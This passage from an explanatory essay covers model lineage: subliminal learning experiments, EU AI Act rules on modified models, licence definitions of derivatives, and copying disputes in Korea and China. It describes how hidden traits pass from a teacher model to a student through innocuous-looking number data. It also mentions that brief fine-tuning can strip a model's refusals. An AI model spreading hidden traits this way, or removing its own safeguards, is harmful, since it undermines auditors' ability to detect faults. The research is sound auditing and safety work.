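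It is less clear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments with a teacher that loves owls can't show whether the student acquires that love or only the concept of owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so an auditor who tests only for the teacher's trait could miss an effect.

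### How well shared weights predict the transfer

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both have the same starting weights. On this view, the link between a trait and its effect on the teacher's numbers is essentially random, so training on those numbers gives the student the trait only if the student has the same link.

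Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They used two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo, in which some models share their starting weights, their training data or both. For each student trained on a biased teacher's numbers, they trained control students on numbers from an unbiased model. They counted the students that gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did.

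| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same finished model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not data | 37% | 2.1 points |
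| OLMo: data, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares was well above chance, so the effect doesn't require shared starting weights. It also transferred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

Only close lineage reliably predicts whether a trait will pass from teacher to student. A student that began as a copy of the teacher's finished base model nearly always acquired some of the preference. Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Zhang and Goldstein's definition of a common origin requires only the same random initial weights, so a pair of models could pass a weight test for common origin and still be no more likely to pass on a trait than an unrelated pair.

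Tang and colleagues also found that some public Pythia models labelled as having different starting weights actually had the same ones, so they had to retrain two models to make the comparison. If they had used the mislabelled models, they could have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between unrelated models.

Part of the signal may simply be how often the biased teacher uses each number, rather than a hidden link between weights. The researchers replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at the biased teacher's frequencies. The new lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers had sharply reduced the transfer, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

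Close lineage no longer gave a consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student writes ordinary text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. Students acquired the preference whether or not they shared weights with the teacher, including in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the unrelated teacher had more effect than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

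This result is easier to explain than the one with numbers. The probabilities cover every token, including animal names, so the student's training data includes the teacher's slightly raised probability for "bear". In a related version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out 43 animal-name tokens sharply reduced the transfer, though a small effect remained when teacher and student came from the same model.

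### What the experiments leave open

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instruction as the training. Without that instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, up from 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter.

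Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights, although they used a much smaller model. Their strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Nearly all their evidence concerns preferences for animals, trees and colours, so it may not apply to serious faults.

The auditor should first check whether E5 learned the mistake directly, as it would have if E1 gives wheelchairs and bicycles similar outputs and E5's makers trained it to imitate those outputs on pictures of wheelchairs. Subliminal learning matters only if they removed every wheelchair from the training pictures and E5 still makes the mistake. In that case, the auditor shouldn't assume that E5's separate random start prevents subliminal learning, because E5 learned from E1's complete output, a long list of numbers for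 each picture, which is more like learning from probabilities than from written text.

### Who answers for a modified model under EU rules

Laws and contracts have to draw a line even when the science is uncertain. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. If another company modifies the model, someone has to decide whether that company becomes a provider too.

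The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as work on the same model. A company could retrain its own model until little of the old mechanism remained, and it would still be the same model under the guidelines. When another company does the work, the result can be a new model with a new provider. The outcome depends partly on who made the change, which is separate from both descent and mechanism.

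The guidelines say that someone who modifies a model should become a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to measure, they suggest a simpler indicator, which is whether the modification took more than a third as many arithmetic operations as training the original model.

If the original model took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, the threshold is 2 × 10²³. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²² operations stays far below it, while one that uses 3 × 10²³ becomes the provider of the modified model.

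If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². For models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones, it is a third of 10²⁵. These substitutes can change the result. A company that uses 5 × 10²² operations to modify the model above adds only a twelfth of the original computing power, but it counts as a provider if it can't find or estimate the original figure.

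According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then must document only their own changes and new training data. The FAQ adds that the guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

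The threshold measures the amount of further training, which is a poor guide to both descent and mechanism. The language model Llemma received further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's, and the weight test still showed beyond reasonable doubt that the two models share an origin. An outside company that did that much further training on a model covered by the rules would become the provider of the resulting model, even though it would obviously be a descendant of the original. A short round of fine-tuning, by contrast, uses very little computing power but can greatly change a model's risk by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

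Small modifications can also add up. Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% of the computing power that went into the version it received. If regulators judge each modification separately, none of the four becomes a provider, although the final model took nearly 2.9 times (1.3⁴) as much computing power to train as the original. The buyer who compared each new model only with the one before had the same problem.

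The rule makes more sense as a way to find someone responsible than as a theory of what a model is. Arbel and colleagues distinguish the legal task of linking each AI agent's actions to a human who can answer for them from the task of telling the agents apart. The Commission's threshold does something like the first task for models, and can do so without settling whether any component is still the same.

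### When an updated system becomes a new one

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in border control or education. These rules apply to whole products, so they could cover a system that contains E1, even though E1 is a narrow image encoder and probably not a general-purpose model. A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A "substantial modification" creates a new system, which needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

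*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies this rule to a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, its provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules and a new kind of explanation. The system's accuracy stays the same, and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Whether it is legally a new system depends largely on what the provider wrote down beforehand, since planned changes don't create a new system. Two hospitals could therefore have systems with identical weights and histories, but only one would be legally new, because its provider hadn't planned for the retraining.

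The Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same system. In another of Ferrario's examples, a vendor offers two airport systems that use the same open-source models to find and identify faces. One is faster and costs much more. Officials regard the two as the same device because passengers are queuing anyway, and the vendor objects. The face-recognition components have the same origin, but that doesn't determine whether the products are worth the same price.

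Ferrario would fill the gap with his criteria of function and trustworthiness. Officials would check these in order, starting with the intended purpose. If the systems differ at any step, evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

Ferrario's procedure works for deciding whether a certificate for one product can cover another, but not for tracing faults. Systems A and B may have different purposes. If they do, the procedure would stop at the first step and conclude that evidence about A doesn't apply to B, even though both contain the weights of E1, the encoder that misses wheelchairs. Ferrario recognises part of the problem. He notes that EU medical device law lets manufacturers reuse clinical evidence from an equivalent device, but that such rules compare whole products and not the AI components inside them.

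### What a licence counts as a derivative

Google's 2024 terms for its Gemma models define a derivative broadly. The definition covers modified versions of Gemma, works based on it, and any other model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs. It explicitly includes distillation and training on synthetic data that Gemma generated, but excludes Gemma's outputs themselves.

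If E1 had a licence like this, E2, E3 and E5 would all be derivatives, and E4 would not. The licence would count E5 because it learned from outputs, and Thakur and Khoury's definition excludes it for the same reason. The two definitions serve different purposes, so neither is mistaken. Google wants its conditions to apply to models that reproduce Gemma's abilities, while Thakur and Khoury want a relation that they can test from weights alone.

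The broad definition is harder to apply, because a weight test can't detect imitation. Even if other evidence showed that E5 learned from E1, E1's owner would still have to prove that E5's makers meant it to perform like E1. Someone who used a few of E1's outputs for another purpose might fall outside the definition.

Even a clearly worded licence can't answer every question about descent. It binds the people who accepted it, and the law is unsettled on how far copyright protects model weights against anyone else.

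### Disputes in South Korea and China

In January 2026, two disputes broke out over a South Korean government programme that required five teams to build national AI models from scratch.

The first dispute concerned Upstage, which had earlier made SOLAR-10.7B from Mistral's layers. The head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's new model, Solar Open 100B, came from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was that the weights in the two models' normalisation layers had a very high cosine similarity. Upstage publicly showed its training records and intermediate checkpoints, and the accuser apologised.

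The similarity was weak evidence because these weights usually start at 1 in every model and stay positive. For example, the lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) and (0.9, 1.2, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the first weight is above average in one list and below average in the other. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them changes the similarity to −0.98.

The other dispute concerned an actual reuse of weights. Critics found that the image encoder in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think was almost identical to the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Naver acknowledged using an outside encoder and said it had done so for compatibility and efficiency, but maintained that the core language model was its own work. Later that month, the science ministry dropped Naver from the programme because the model didn't meet its standard of independence.

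Naver and its critics largely agreed about the facts. The encoder descended from Alibaba's, and nobody showed that the language model did. They disagreed about whether one borrowed component mattered to the claim that Naver had built the system from scratch. The ministry said teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and train them again. E4 would pass this test, and E2 and E3 would fail. E5 would also pass because it started from new random weights, even though it learned everything from another model's outputs. A government that wants to avoid dependence on foreign models would also need a rule for distillation.

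In the July 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, the two sides didn't agree on the facts, so the dispute never reached this stage. An anonymous group measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer of Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and compared how this spread changed from layer to layer. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models and concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by further training Alibaba's model.

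In its denial, Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, said the architecture was an original design for Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source work, and said it had followed the licences. Models can share code but have separate weights, so this admission doesn't confirm the accusation.

The correlation doesn't confirm it either. The PDF method, which also compares the spread of weights, scored two unrelated models at 0.956, so a figure of 0.927 could occur without copying. Extensive changes after copying could also lower the score, so the figure doesn't rule out copying by Huawei. Dated checkpoints from Pangu's early training would be better evidence, as Upstage's were in its case, if an independent expert could examine them.

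### Choosing the criterion by purpose

The auditor can often use both criteria in sequence. Lineage records and weight tests take fairly little work, so they are a good way to decide which models to examine. Tests of mechanism take more work, but only they can show whether an old explanation still holds. When tracing a fault, she should also examine models that learned from the faulty model's outputs or from the same data. Otherwise she would find E2 and E3 but miss E4 and E5.

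In other cases, only one criterion is relevant. If a licence covers every modified version of E1, for example, descent determines whether it covers a given encoder. A researcher who wants to know whether all image encoders detect wheels in the same way learns little from ten descendants of E1, because they may share the mechanism only through inheritance. When a law sets its own test, anyone subject to it must apply that test, even if it matches neither criterion.

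| Purpose | Criterion to use | Evidence needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| applying a licence | descent, plus training on outputs if the licence covers it | the licence's definition, with a hash or weight test for copying, or training records and odd shared mistakes for imitation | treating similar outputs as proof of copying, or changed behaviour as an escape from the licence |
| relying on an earlier safety finding | mechanism and current behaviour | the original test repeated on the new model, and an intervention with a control | assuming that a good result passes to every descendant |
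| tracing a defect | descent, training on outputs and shared data to find candidates, then mechanism to confirm the cause | a lineage record for each component, and a test of each candidate | checking only the models with copied weights |
| generalising a scientific explanation | mechanism, at a stated level of description | interventions with corresponding effects in models of separate origin | counting several descendants of one model as independent confirmations |
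| meeting a regulatory duty | the test in the relevant rule | in the EU, who modified a general-purpose model and with how much computing power, or whether a change to a high-risk system was planned and affects its purpose or compliance | assuming that a model that is legally the same still works in the same way |
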